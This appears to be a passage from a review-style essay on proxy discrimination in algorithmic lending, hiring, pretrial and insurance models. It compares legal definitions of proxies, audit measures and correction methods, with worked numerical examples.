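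Kilbertus and colleagues leave it to the modeler to decide which variables count as proxies. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds that American judges make such decisions too. Courts have called geographic location and ancestry proxies for race, but have declined to apply the label to pending criminal charges and to hairstyles heavily associated with race. The article concludes that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy, and that programmers who choose which inputs to remove are making normative decisions that once belonged to judges.

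According to Hellman, those decisions depend on two questions. One is what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. In Hellman's example, Jack consciously rejects race as a factor but unconsciously sees Jamal, who is Black, as less qualified, and hires Jane, who is white. If "because of" refers to the reasons Jack would recognize, he did not discriminate by race, and only intentional proxies can count. If it refers to causes, he did discriminate, and all three families remain possible.

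The right account of proxies may also depend on why the law protects a trait, so one account may suit genetic information and another may suit race. Prince and Schwarcz list several aims that proxy discrimination undermines, including sharing risk across society, limiting the effects of past discrimination and not deterring people from socially valuable behavior. If a ban on genetic pricing exists to share the cost of bad luck, charging members of the Facebook group more defeats that aim, however innocent the group's history. But the history behind a zip code matters a great deal if a ban on racial discrimination exists to limit the effects of past injustice.

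Hellman herself argues that discrimination concerns causes, and that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them. A variable is a normative proxy if the trait is among the causes of the outcome and using the variable expresses much the same thing as using the trait. Wellesley counts because people know it as a women's college. Zip code plausibly counts because the history of redlining has given it a racial meaning, though Hellman considers this a closer case. Preferring applicants whose parents did not attend college does not count, even if a university adopts the preference to increase racial diversity, because it is much less likely to demean anyone.

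These rulings depend on a theory that the draft does not defend. Hellman defines discrimination in terms of a person's perception of the trait, but a hiring model without data on sex involves no such perception. Hellman can therefore count attending Wellesley as a proxy for sex only by treating the causal chain from sex to college to score as enough.

Hellman's more general claim, that calling a trait a proxy is a verdict that it should be treated like the protected trait, doesn't depend on these rulings. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, a court need not decide whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of what disability is, since it should treat the refusal as disability discrimination either way. The same may sometimes be true of neighborhood and race. But on Hellman's view, it is circular to argue in court that zip code should be treated like race because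 it is a proxy for race, since calling it a proxy already means that it should be treated that way.

### What this means for the scale of substitution

How closely a variable correlates with a protected trait decides whether it is a proxy only under definitions based on the strength of that correlation. Datta and colleagues start from such a definition, requiring a proxy to predict the trait perfectly and to affect the model's output. Fagan also relies on the strength of the correlation when he treats using a perfect substitute as equivalent to using the trait.

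For Prince and Schwarcz, the strength of a variable's correlation with a protected trait affects how much it can do as a proxy, but not whether it is one. The Facebook group correlates less closely with the trait it stands in for than the zip code does, yet all of its predictive power comes from the gene. Some connection is still necessary, since a variable unrelated to the trait could not reveal it. When the correlation is very strong, collinearity also makes their test hard to apply.

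On an intentional account, a close correlation is only evidence of a discriminatory purpose, as in Fagan's example of applicants' accents. A weak correlation doesn't rule one out, since the employer with the hobby rule deliberately chose a poor substitute.

On Johnson's account, how closely a variable currently correlates with a trait matters only if it helps show that a model represents the trait itself. On the older historical account that Hellman criticized, a variable counts as a proxy only if its correlation with the trait has a discriminatory origin, and even a weak correlation of that kind is enough.

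Hellman's expressive test depends on how people understand the variable. A close correlation with a protected trait contributes to that understanding when it is common knowledge, as with Wellesley, a women's college. A combination of browsing habits could identify every woman in an applicant pool without anyone recognizing what it meant, and using it might then express nothing about women. Someone who wants the law to cover that case needs a reason for protecting sex other than what a decision expresses.

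## Measuring how much a model relies on a proxy

To find out whether a model relies on a proxy, an auditor has to measure both capacity (how well an input reveals the trait) and use (how far the scores depend on that input), because neither is enough alone. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a set of face photographs from which a modern learning algorithm could probably predict skin color accurately. A face-recognition program trained on the same photographs may still not use that information in a way that disadvantages any racial group. A model may also depend heavily on an input that reveals nothing about the trait, such as a driving test whose results are unrelated to sex.

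An auditor can measure how much a linear model relies on an input by multiplying the input's coefficient by its standard deviation. The coefficient alone is not enough because it depends on the input's units. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points for each thousand dollars of income. Entering income in single dollars would reduce the coefficient to 0.0005 without changing any score. If incomes have a standard deviation of $5,000, income contributes a standard deviation of 2.5 points to the scores in either unit. If the model also adds six points for living in one of two equally populated zip codes, zip code contributes a standard deviation of 3 points, so the model relies on it slightly more than on income.

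Many machine-learned models have no single coefficient for each input. The auditor can instead intervene by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and running the model again. The auditor repeats this for many applicants, because an input such as zip code might matter only for those with low incomes.

### Finding proxies inside a model

In 2017, Datta and colleagues combined capacity and use in a method for models that make yes/no decisions. The auditor splits the program into an intermediate calculation, P, and the rest of the program, which takes P's result as an input. The next step is to measure how closely P is associated with the protected trait, for example by mutual information. The auditor then gives each applicant the value of P that belongs to another applicant, chosen at random, and counts how often the decision changes:

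influence of P = Pr[Ŷ(X) ≠ Ŷ′(X, P(X′))].

Here X is the applicant's own data and X′ is the other applicant's. Ŷ is the original decision, and Ŷ′ is the decision after P is replaced with the other applicant's value. The auditor repeats this test for each possible P and flags any whose association and influence both exceed their set thresholds.

Suppose everyone in the north of a town is white, everyone in the south is Black, and the two areas have equal populations. Half the people in each area earn more than $40,000, and a bank lends only to those who earn that much and live in the north. The bank's area check is a perfect proxy for race. Replacing an applicant's area with that of a randomly chosen applicant changes it half the time, and the change affects the decision only for the half who earn enough. The decision therefore changes for a quarter of applicants, which gives the area check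 an influence of 0.25. A second bank considers area only for the 2 percent of applicants whose incomes are right at the cutoff. Its area check is also a perfect proxy for race, but has an influence of only 0.01.

This search is too expensive to run on large models, and it doesn't cover models that produce a score. In 2018, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted it to linear regression, where a faster search is possible. They define a component of the model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ as any sum

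P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

where each α is between 0 and 1. The fractions matter because all of one input plus 70 percent of another may form a proxy even if neither input does so alone. For a protected trait Z,

association = Cov(P, Z)² / [Var(P) × Var(Z)],

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ).

Association is the R-squared between a component of the model and the protected trait. Influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the model's scores. Influence can exceed 1 because parts of a model can cancel each other out.

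Suppose that a model's scores have a variance of 100, of which zip code contributes 9 and income 91, and that income is unrelated to both zip code and race. Zip code has an R-squared of 0.36 with race, so the zip code component has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 0.09. Mixing in some of the income term weakens the association but increases the influence. An auditor who accepts an association as low as 0.05 can find a component with an influence of 0.65. The amount of "proxy use" in a model thus depends on the threshold, and readers learn very little from an audit that reports only one of the two figures.

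Yeom and colleagues find the strongest proxies by treating variables as arrows. The closer an arrow points to the direction of the trait, or to its exact opposite, the stronger the association. Longer arrows have more influence. Their algorithm searches for the longest component within a certain angle of the trait. The exact version can be hard to solve, so they also offer an approximate one. It flags every model that contains a proxy above the thresholds, but sometimes also flags a model that doesn't.

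The search can find a proxy that a comparison of group averages would miss. In one example, someone "repairs" a racially discriminatory policing model by arbitrarily lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the averages match. The other members are no better off. But the repaired model still contains the original as a component, so an auditor can find it.

### Two tests on policing data

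Yeom and colleagues first tested the method on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as perpetrator or victim. The model had eight inputs, including age, earlier arrests for violent offenses and gang membership. The researchers had the scores but not the model, so they trained a linear regression on 290,085 people with complete records to imitate it.

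The proxies for race were weak. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.02, the most influential had an influence of 0.23. Among those with an association of at least 0.05, the highest influence was below 0.01. Gang membership was the input most closely associated with race. Because it is also a plausible cause of involvement in violence, the researchers tried exempting it, which means ignoring proxies whose strength comes from that input. The remaining components all had an association with race below 0.033.

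Yeom and colleagues considered these results consistent with the model creator's claim to have avoided variables that could lead to discrimination. That reading is a little generous, because their imitation explained about 80 percent of the variation in the real scores, and a proxy could contribute to the other 20 percent. A squared correlation is also a poor way to detect proxies that affect small groups. The 100 university applicants from single-race schools, for example, would produce an association of only 0.008, far below the 0.05 that they suggest as roughly the highest sensible threshold.

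The second test used a deliberately naive model built to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. None of its 90 inputs, most of which came from the 1990 census, directly measured race. The protected trait was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. This time the proxies were very strong. A combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34, while the best single input had an association of 0.73. Another component had an influence of 14.5, because other inputs canceled most of its variation in the final score. Exempting any one input made little difference, since related inputs could replace it.

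The model's predictions had an association of 0.65 with racial makeup, compared with 0.48 for the actual crime rates. Yeom and colleagues describe this as the model amplifying a bias. However, some increase is normal in any regression, because predictions leave out the variation in crime that the inputs can't explain, and the remaining variation can be more strongly associated with race.

Both methods flag every association with the trait. Income would count as a proxy for race even if it predicted repayment equally well within each racial group, unless the auditor exempted it. The 2018 method allows only one exemption. Newer measures from insurance research separate an input's role in predicting the outcome from its role as a stand-in for the trait, and some of them work on any set of prices, whatever model produced them.

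### Total proxy power

Fagan proposes a single number for a whole model, called total proxy power. For each input, the analyst multiplies the strength of its correlation with the trait by its importance in explaining the outcome, and then adds up the results:

total proxy power = Σ (correlation with the trait × importance).

In Fagan's illustration, two lending models each predict repayment with 95 percent accuracy. One uses credit score, income and age, and has a proxy power of 0.08 for race. The other uses digital traces, such as the applicant's device and email provider, and has a proxy power of 0.05. Fagan would prefer the second model as the less discriminatory alternative and would base legal limits on such comparisons.

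The formula sensibly includes both capacity and use, but the total depends on how the analyst measures importance. Fagan suggests adding inputs one at a time and noting how much each raises R-squared. With this method, the order of the inputs can change the total even when the model stays the same. Suppose high school alone explains 10 percent of the variation in repayment, zip code alone explains 8 percent, and the two together explain 12 percent. The correlation with race is 0.8 for high school and 0.6 for zip code. If the analyst adds high school first, its importance is 10 percent, zip code's is 2 percent, and total proxy power is 0.092. If the analyst adds zip code first, its importance is 8 percent, high school's is 4 percent, and the total is 0.080.

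Adding up each input's proxy power also misses joint proxies. In the company where badge color and site together reveal every employee's sex, neither alone correlates with sex, so a model that uses both to penalize women would have a total proxy power of zero. Fagan acknowledges that multiplying correlation by importance is intuitive but "potentially inaccurate".

### Why the R-squared shortcut can rank models backwards

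As a shortcut, Fagan also suggests regressing repayment on the model's inputs, then adding race and checking how much the R-squared rises. If it rises from 65 to 70 percent, Fagan takes race to explain 5 percent of repayment in that model. By this measure, a competing model with a larger rise would be more discriminatory.

However, the rise measures what race can add to the inputs, which is very little if the inputs already reveal race. Suppose inputs unrelated to race explain 60 percent of the variation in repayment, and race explains another 10 percent. One bank uses only the unrelated inputs. Three others each add one variable that predicts repayment only by revealing race: zip code (which has an R-squared with race of 36 percent), high school (64 percent), or an exact copy of race. All figures in the table are percentages.

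| Added variable | R-squared without race | R-squared with race | Rise | Variation in scores that race explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Zip code | 63.6 | 70 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| High school | 66.4 | 70 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Exact copy of race | 70 | 70 | 0 | 14.3 |

The shortcut ranks these models backwards, giving a perfect result to the bank that in effect uses race and the worst result to the bank whose scores are unrelated to race.

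Comparing only models of equal accuracy, as in Fagan's example, doesn't help. If the first bank found better inputs, still unrelated to race, and reached an R-squared of 70 percent without any proxy, adding race would raise it to 80 percent. The rise would still be 10 points, compared with zero for the bank with the exact copy.

The rise can also be zero when a model does not rely on a proxy for race, for example if race affects repayment only through income and the bank has accurate incomes. The shortcut therefore cannot distinguish a model that uses the real cause of repayment from one that uses a substitute for race.

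Fagan does not give this warning but gives several others about the method. R-squared may be inaccurate if the model is biased. It also tends to be higher in models with many variables, so adding race may raise it more in a small model than in a large one. The analyst must repeat the calculation for each protected trait. Fagan says that whether the shortcut is a good measure depends on context and requires careful analysis.

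A simple improvement is to regress the model's scores on race, instead of adding race to a regression that predicts repayment. The last column of the table shows the result, which puts the four banks in the right order. But this figure includes every racial difference in the scores, even those that come from income, so it measures disparity rather than reliance on a proxy.

### Measures from insurance pricing

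An insurer has a legitimate reason to charge risky drivers more, so insurance researchers have tried to isolate the part of a price that comes from guessing a protected trait. Suppose an insurer deletes the trait and predicts claims as accurately as it can from the remaining inputs, x. Its price is then

price(x) = Σ cost(x, d) × Pr(d | x),

where cost(x, d) is the expected claims of a customer in group d with inputs x, and the sum runs over the groups. Pr(d | x) is the probability that a customer with those inputs belongs to group d. The insurer need never calculate this probability, but its price reflects it all the same.

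Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, define a price as free of proxy discrimination if the weights on the groups are the same for every customer:

proxy-free price(x) = c + Σ v(d) × cost(x, d).

Here c is a constant, and the weights v(d) are at least zero and add up to at most 1. Their measure, PD, is the distance from the actual price to the closest proxy-free price:

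PD = smallest average of [price(x) − proxy-free price(x)]² / variance of price(x).

PD runs from 0 to 1. In the paper's worked example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a customer's probability of belonging to group 1 equals x. Claims cost 0.5 + x, plus 1 for members of group 1. The most accurate price that doesn't use group membership is 0.5 + 2x. Half of its slope reflects the real effect of x, and the other half comes from guessing the group. A customer with x = 0.9 pays 2.3, compared with 1.9 under the closest proxy-free price, 1 + x. The PD of the 0.5 + 2x price is 1/4. An insurer that charged 3x would collect the same on average but charge customers with a high x even more, and PD would rise to 4/9.

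Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to motor policies from an anonymous insurer that records customers' ethnicity but does not use it to set prices. The data covered 165,511 policy-years and five ethnic groups, identified only by number. Group 1 had 36 claims per 100 policy-years, and the others had between 23 and 26. PD was 0.00277 for prices calculated without ethnicity, so the typical distance from the closest proxy-free price was about 5 percent of the standard deviation of prices. The effect was strongest for group 1, especially for drivers around age 20.

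Most of the price difference between ethnic groups did not come from proxies. Ethnicity explained 6.4 percent of the variation in prices calculated without it, and still explained 5.3 percent after the researchers removed the effect of inferring ethnicity from other variables.

They also divided PD among the inputs. The largest share went to an input they call covariate 17, whose meaning they withhold for commercial reasons. Its third category contains 17 percent of group 1 and less than 2 percent of each other group. Group 1 makes up only 9 percent of the portfolio but, based on the groups' sizes, roughly two-thirds of the drivers in that category. A few inputs had negative shares, meaning they reduced proxy discrimination.

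PD can miss proxying that makes prices flatter. In the worked example, if the probability of belonging to the expensive group instead falls with x, as 0.75 − 0.5x, the most accurate price without the trait becomes 1.25 + 0.5x. This price still uses x to guess the group, which halves the slope. But PD is zero, because the weights are allowed to add up to less than 1, so a proxy-free price can also have a slope of 0.5.

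Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, propose a measure that does detect this. They split the slope of the price into two parts:

change in price per unit of x = direct effect + proxy effect.

For a trait with two groups,

proxy effect = change in Pr(group 1 | x) per unit of x × [cost(x, 1) − cost(x, 0)].

The direct effect is the slope when the guess about the customer's group is held fixed. It is 1 in both examples, while the proxy effect is 1 in the original and −0.5 in the altered one. Under the formula, an input has no proxy effect if it reveals nothing about the trait or if the two groups cost the same.

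One test used public motor-insurance data, with gender as the protected trait and age as the input. Women's expected claims were about 33 percent lower than those of otherwise similar men, but age predicted gender so weakly that the proxy effect was small. When the researchers altered the data to make the link between age and gender about ten times steeper, the proxy effects grew about tenfold.

The second test by Abootalebi and colleagues covered 172,559 policyholders and eleven categorical rating factors. Categories have no slope, so they changed one factor at a time for 1,000 customers and split each change in premium into a direct and a proxy part. The median direct change was 9.6 percent of the average premium, and the median proxy change was 0.24 percent. Women's expected claims were only 7.7 percent higher than those of otherwise similar men, so even a change that took a customer from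 certainly male to certainly female could have had only a modest proxy effect. Customers in one influential category were more likely to be women but less likely to claim, so the category's proxy effect worked against its direct effect, as in the altered example.

These small effects concern gender in two portfolios, and the ethnicity results show that another trait can matter more. Neither measure gives a reliable answer for an exact substitute, such as the factory's changing rooms, because both formulas require the expected outcome for a man who uses the women's room. The data contain no such man, so the answer will depend on how the analyst's software estimates that outcome.

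### When nobody recorded the trait

An auditor can measure an input's influence without knowing anyone's race or sex, by running the model on altered data. For some one-way substitutes, the auditor can also tell from the input's name which group it affects. If a promotion model takes points off for attending a women's college, the auditor doesn't need data on sex to know that the penalty affects women.

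For less obvious proxies, the auditor needs to know the trait for at least some people. In earlier work, Lindholm and colleagues trained a single neural network to estimate both the expected cost for each group and the probability that a policyholder belonged to it, although the insurer had recorded the trait for only some of its policies. An auditor could also survey a sample of applicants. Either way, people who disclose their ethnicity may differ from those who don't, so the auditor should check that the sample resembles the rest.

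The other option is to estimate the trait, for example from surnames and addresses. This can be badly misleading if the model uses the same information. Suppose one zip code is 80 percent group B and the other is 20 percent, and an auditor estimates race from zip code alone, using those percentages as each resident's probability of belonging to group B. Zip code will then correlate perfectly with estimated race, although its correlation with actual race is only 0.6.

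The estimates can reverse a comparison between two models. In the earlier lending example, scoring applicants by zip code produced an average gap of 3.6 points between the racial groups, and scoring them by high school produced a gap of 6.4. If school and zip code are unrelated among people of the same race, an auditor who weights applicants by these estimated probabilities will get the first gap right but put the second at only 2.3 points, which makes the high school model look fairer. Adding surnames would reduce the error, but the auditor could measure it with a small sample of applicants who state their own race.

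## Removing proxies from a model or limiting their weight

A bank that finds a proxy in its model can delete the variable, or correct or limit its weight. To compare these remedies, we need to separate the part of the weight that reflects the variable's own connection with repayment from the part that comes from the variable's use as a stand-in for race.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose a town has a north side and a south side of equal size, each with its own zip code. An applicant's chance of repaying, in percent, follows the rule

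repayment = 90 + b × north + g × group B.

Here "north" is 1 for people on the north side and 0 for everyone else, and "group B" is 1 for members of that group and 0 for members of group A. If a bank fits a model without race, the weight on living in the north becomes

b + g·d,

where d is the slope of race on zip code. In this town, that is group B's share of the north minus its share of the south.

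Suppose rents are lower in the north, so people there are 2 percentage points more likely to repay than people of the same race in the south (b = 2). Group B is 10 points less likely to repay than group A in either area (g = −10), and makes up 65 percent of the north and 35 percent of the south (d = 0.3). The model without race gives the north a weight of 2 − 10 × 0.3 = −1, so applicants lose a point for living in the area where it is easier to repay. That weight matches the average repayment rates, which are 85.5 percent in the north and 86.5 percent in the south, but the north's rate is lower only because more of its residents belong to group B.

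Yang and Dobbie stress that this formula holds mechanically, whether or not the weights represent causes. The proxy part, g·d, is zero only if race adds nothing to the prediction or zip code does not track race.

### Deleting the variable, or everything like it

Deleting zip code sets its weight to zero, so the bank loses the 2 points of real information along with the 3 points of guesswork. The deletion may not remove the guesswork from the model, because if high school stays in, its weight will include g times the slope of race on high school.

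To be sure of removing every proxy for race, a bank would have to delete every input that correlates with race. Yang and Dobbie tested whether any inputs would remain after such a deletion in pretrial risk assessment, using records of 264,379 Black and white men arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and released before trial. They examined eleven inputs similar to those in a common risk assessment tool, such as age, current charge and earlier failures to appear in court. All eleven correlated with race, so none would remain.

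With so many records, however, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Ten percent of the white defendants faced property charges, compared with 9 percent of the Black defendants. A developer could tolerate a proxy effect that small and keep the input. But Black defendants had on average more than twice as many earlier misdemeanor convictions as white defendants, so the developer would have to remove criminal history, which provides much of the tool's information.

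### Training with the trait, then neutralizing it

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method that removes the part of a variable's weight that comes from its acting as a proxy for race and keeps the rest. The developer trains the model with race included, so race gets its own weight of −10 and zip code its true weight of 2. When the bank scores applicants, it enters the same value of race for everyone, usually the average. Half the town belongs to group B, so the average is 0.5 and every applicant loses 5 points.

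| Model | Weight on north | Score in north | Score in south | Group B's average minus group A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and zip code | 2 | 92 (A), 82 (B) | 90 (A), 80 (B) | −9.4 |
| Zip code only | −1 | 85.5 | 86.5 | −0.3 |
| Neither | 0 | 86 | 86 | 0 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 2 | 87 | 85 | +0.6 |

Group B's average score is slightly better than group A's under the corrected model because more of its members live in the north, where rents are low. If living in the north made repayment harder, group B's average would be worse. The method does not aim to equalize the averages, and a mediator such as income keeps a weight based on how well it predicts repayment among people of the same race.

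Pope and Sydnor's method often preserves accuracy better than an outright ban on contentious variables, as they say, but it does worse in this town. The most accurate weight for a bank that cannot see an applicant's race is −1. Deleting zip code sets the weight to 0, which is off by 1, while the corrected weight is off by 3. With a single input, the correction is more accurate than deletion if b and g·d have the same sign, or if b is more than twice as large as g·d in absolute value. Otherwise, the proxy part was offsetting so much of the true effect that the bank predicts better without zip code than with the corrected weight.

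Abootalebi and colleagues describe a more general version that insurance researchers use. It produces one of the proxy-free prices defined earlier, typically weighting each group by its share of the insurer's whole portfolio. It works even if the trait affects some customers' costs more than others'.

### Results on pretrial data

Yang and Dobbie call Pope and Sydnor's method "colorblinding inputs" and add an alternative, "minorities as whites", in which the developer trains the model on white defendants only and applies the resulting weights to everyone. They reason that biased policing may distort Black defendants' records, making the link between past arrests and future conduct more trustworthy among white defendants.

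Estimating a model's weights from white defendants does not always reduce a proxy's weight by much. In Yang and Dobbie's invented group of 100 defendants, a criminal record adds 70.7 points to the predicted risk of missing court when the model omits race, 66.6 points with weights from white defendants, and 54.1 points with colorblinding. Yang and Dobbie also acknowledge that neither method repairs the distorted records.

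They then simulated releasing the half of the New York defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Seventy-six percent of the defendants were Black.

| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6 | 8.35 |
| Race left out | 69.5 | 8.38 |
| Colorblinding | 70.4 | 8.40 |
| Weights from white defendants | 70.3 | 8.42 |

Most of the change comes from leaving race out, and the corrections add less than one percentage point. Yang and Dobbie estimate that colorblinding, applied across the city over the same period, would have led to the release of about 3,500 more Black defendants and to 76 more missed appearances. Because the total number released is fixed, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have been released. Accuracy falls very little, partly because it was already low. Even the model that included race explained less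 than 5 percent of the variation in who missed court.

### Unstable corrections

These corrections depend on a good estimate of the weight attributable to race. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, doubts that machine learning can supply one. "Orthogonalizing" an input means keeping only the part of its predictive power that is unrelated to the trait. Many learning algorithms use regularization, which penalizes large weights so that the model relies on a few inputs and gives the others less weight. When many inputs correlate with race and with each other, the algorithm's choice among them can be nearly arbitrary.

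In the East High example, suppose one model puts all its weight on race and scores group A at 90 and group B at 80. Another puts all its weight on high school and scores West High at 89 and East High at 81. Individual repayment is so hard to predict that race explains only 2 percent of its variation and school 1.3 percent, so in a small sample the algorithm might produce either model. If the bank then gives everyone the same value for race, the first model scores every applicant at 85, while the second model's scores don't change. The two models are almost equally accurate, but the first now leaves no gap between the groups and the second leaves a gap of 6.4 points. Gillis found that differences between models led to meaningfully different disparities after this kind of correction.

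The objection is weaker for a plain regression with eleven inputs and a quarter of a million records, like the one for New York, than for a lender's model with hundreds of overlapping inputs. A developer can test for this problem by retraining the model on different random samples and checking whether the corrected scores stay about the same. If they don't, the lender has little basis for saying it has removed race.

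### Using a protected trait in order to ignore it

Both of Yang and Dobbie's methods require race during training, which makes many lawyers uneasy. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021) sets out the argument in their favor for lending, which is that training and screening are separate stages. The algorithm uses race to set its weights but is not given the race of the person it is scoring, so there is formally no differential treatment.

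Prince and Schwarcz replied that the process "in a very real sense" does discriminate explicitly, even though its purpose is to prevent the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie disagree. They read the constitutional rule against racial classification as forbidding different treatment because of race, and under their methods two defendants who differ only in race always get the same score. They also point out that American courts have not applied their strictest review to some official uses of race, such as the census and police descriptions of suspects.

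Yang and Dobbie make a stronger case for colorblinding than for the alternative, in which the developer uses race to decide whose records to include. Even with colorblinding, a white defendant who would have gone free under the old weights could complain that the city chose the new ones with race in mind. In 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of no one using either method.

Many lenders have no data on race to train a model with. If they estimate race from names and addresses, errors in the estimates will make the model's weight on race less accurate, and the other inputs will still act partly as proxies for race.

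### Why no correction works on a perfect substitute

A correction relies on data about people whose proxy doesn't match their trait. In the town, the bank can estimate b and g separately because some members of group A live in the north and some members of group B live in the south. In the factory, all the men and none of the women use changing room 1, so the employer can learn from the data only that b and g add up to −4 points. This problem is called perfect collinearity. Neutralizing sex removes the whole penalty if the software assigns all 4 points to sex, but none of it if the software assigns them to the room. Training on women alone also fails, because the data would then include nobody who uses room 1. The employer therefore has to decide on grounds other than the data whether to keep the changing room in the model.

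When a proxy is a near-perfect substitute for a protected trait, the two fail to match for only a few people, and the estimate of the proxy's own weight depends heavily on those people. Suppose two schools are the same size, and one is 99 percent group B and the other 1 percent. A bank would need about 25 times as many records to estimate the school's own weight as it would if school and race were unrelated. For the town's zip codes, it would need only about 1.1 times as many.

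Paternity leave is a one-way substitute for sex, because only men take it but not all men do. The employer can therefore compare men who took leave with men who did not, and estimate the weight of leave separately from the weight of being male. Any weight that leave still has after this correction affects only men, so the employer must still choose whether to keep or drop the column.

### Fagan's three rules

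Fagan avoids corrections altogether. Instead of adjusting a model's weights, a court or regulator would rule out certain inputs or compare whole models.

Fagan thinks banning all proxies would usually make little sense, because a full ban does not account for the benefits of accurate decisions or the cost of developing alternatives. There is a limited case for banning perfect and near-perfect substitutes when other inputs would serve the same purpose. For example, a university that can predict grades from test scores does not need a high school variable that reveals race. Fagan would still allow a perfect substitute for sex or age if a business needs it and has no alternative.

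For imperfect substitutes, Fagan proposes that if two models are equally accurate, the decision-maker must use the one with less total proxy power. Total proxy power is a sum that combines each input's correlation with the protected trait and its importance to the prediction.

Where models are too close to rank with confidence, Fagan suggests capping how much R-squared may rise when an analyst adds race to the model. If experience showed that 5 percentage points was a fair margin of error, a university whose model stayed below that could stop searching for alternatives, and courts would ignore differences between models that both passed. Fagan expects such caps to suit stable fields such as lending and admissions, and would let the limit change as models improve.

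The cap is a sensible way to save on litigation, but it would not work with this measure. Under a 5-point cap, the one of the previous section's four banks that uses an exact copy of race would pass, and the one whose inputs are unrelated to race would fail. The cap could work with a better measure, such as the distance between a model's scores and the closest scores free of proxies.

### Undergraduate major

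Fagan illustrates the comparison with an employer that must hire 100 people from thousands of résumés. Its model predicts how much each candidate will add to annual profit. One input is undergraduate major, which correlates strongly with sex. With major in the model, the employer would hire 60 men and 40 women. Without it, the employer would hire 50 of each. Either way, the model predicts that the hires will add $20 million to annual profit. The employer therefore can't easily claim that it needs undergraduate major, so the rule requires it to drop the variable.

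Equal projections are not enough to show this, because each model generates its own projections. Fagan's fuller test compares both models' predictions with the known contributions of existing employees. The comparison has to use the size of the errors, because overestimates and underestimates would cancel in a plain average of actual minus predicted profit. An ordinary regression would score zero by that measure on its own training data, whatever its inputs.

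The words "equally accurate" pose a deeper problem. In an ordinary regression, removing an input leaves accuracy on the training data exactly unchanged only if every prediction also stays the same. The employer would then hire the same 100 people, and the split could not move from 60–40 to 50–50. Fagan partly concedes this in a footnote, observing that employers will drop an input that adds no explanatory power to save the cost of collecting it. Two different models can be equally accurate on new data, but exact equality will be rare. The rule therefore matters mainly when the models are nearly equal in accuracy, and someone must then decide how large a difference to allow.

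In Fagan's example of a bank with divorced borrowers, marital status determines every default. The bank replaces surname changes and joint accounts with military service, which is unrelated to marital status but predicts default perfectly. Such a discovery is impossible, not just unlikely as Fagan says, because a variable unrelated to marital status could not predict defaults that marital status fully determines. When a trait is itself predictive, removing its proxies generally reduces accuracy unless the bank finds new information.

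### When accuracy falls

Fagan considers a variable that raises profit by $100 per employee a year, or 0.05% of a $200,000 contribution per hire, but produces a very unbalanced workforce. Fagan points out that requiring the employer to drop the variable, though intuitively appealing, changes the employer's lawful goal from maximum profit to something slightly less. Fagan mostly leaves that choice to lawmakers but suggests that courts might come to treat such small differences as "practical equivalence".

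The New York simulations give some idea of how often a near-tie is available. Yang and Dobbie compared their two methods with the model that leaves out race, at release rates of 50, 70 and 90 percent. In five of the six comparisons, the corrected model released a larger share of Black defendants. The rate of missed appearances rose by between 0.02 and 0.29 percentage points in all but one case. In that case, colorblinding at a 90 percent release rate, the share of Black defendants released rose from 74.28 to 74.33 percent and missed appearances fell from 12.61 to 12.60 percent. A court that insisted on no loss of accuracy would have accepted only that alternative, which changes almost nothing, but tolerating a loss of 0.02 points would have allowed the larger change at the 50 percent rate.

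Lindholm and colleagues found a similar result when they examined a motor insurance portfolio in 2026. The insurer's prices were already so close to proxy-free prices that it could have switched to them with little loss of accuracy, but most of the price difference between ethnic groups would have remained.

### When two traits conflict

Reducing a model's reliance on proxies for one trait can increase its reliance on proxies for another. Suppose the employer in Fagan's example adds military history to its model and now hires equal numbers of men and women, but makes fewer offers to Native Americans. Fagan suggests choosing the model with the lowest average proxy power across traits, taking into account how many candidates have each trait. The two aims no longer conflict if there are no Native American applicants.

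Averaging proxy power across traits can hide a serious problem with one of them. A model with a proxy power of 0.02 for sex and 0.10 for race averages 0.06, so it would rank better than a model that scores 0.07 on both. Weighting by the number of candidates makes this worse for small groups, whose losses would hardly affect the average.

The statistical corrections handle several traits more easily. With one of Yang and Dobbie's methods, a developer can include both race and sex in training and then enter the average of each for everyone. With their other method, the developer has to pick a single reference group, such as white women, and apply its weights to everyone else.

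### Who has to search

In American lending and employment cases based on disparate impact, the plaintiff has traditionally had to produce the less discriminatory alternative. That was reasonable when the alternative was a different strength test, but it is harder to defend when the employer's model has hundreds of inputs and the rejected applicant has never seen it. Black, Koepke, Kim and others would require companies to make a reasonable search for one themselves, a proposal Fagan discusses.

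Fagan opposes making a company search for a model with less proxy power, because a company that benefits from its current model has an incentive to stop looking early, and a court would have to examine the code and data to decide whether it had looked hard enough. Fagan proposes a competition between the company and the plaintiffs instead. They would set aside test data that represent the company's applicants, and each side would build a model without seeing those data. The winner would be the model that achieves the company's goal with the least proxy power. Class actions and contingency fees could pay for the plaintiffs' work.

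A competition also needs a measurable goal, such as loan repayment, which rules out Harvard's aim of training future leaders. If an employer has never stated its goal, Fagan would let the plaintiffs propose a plausible one, such as profit, and then require the employer to state its own.

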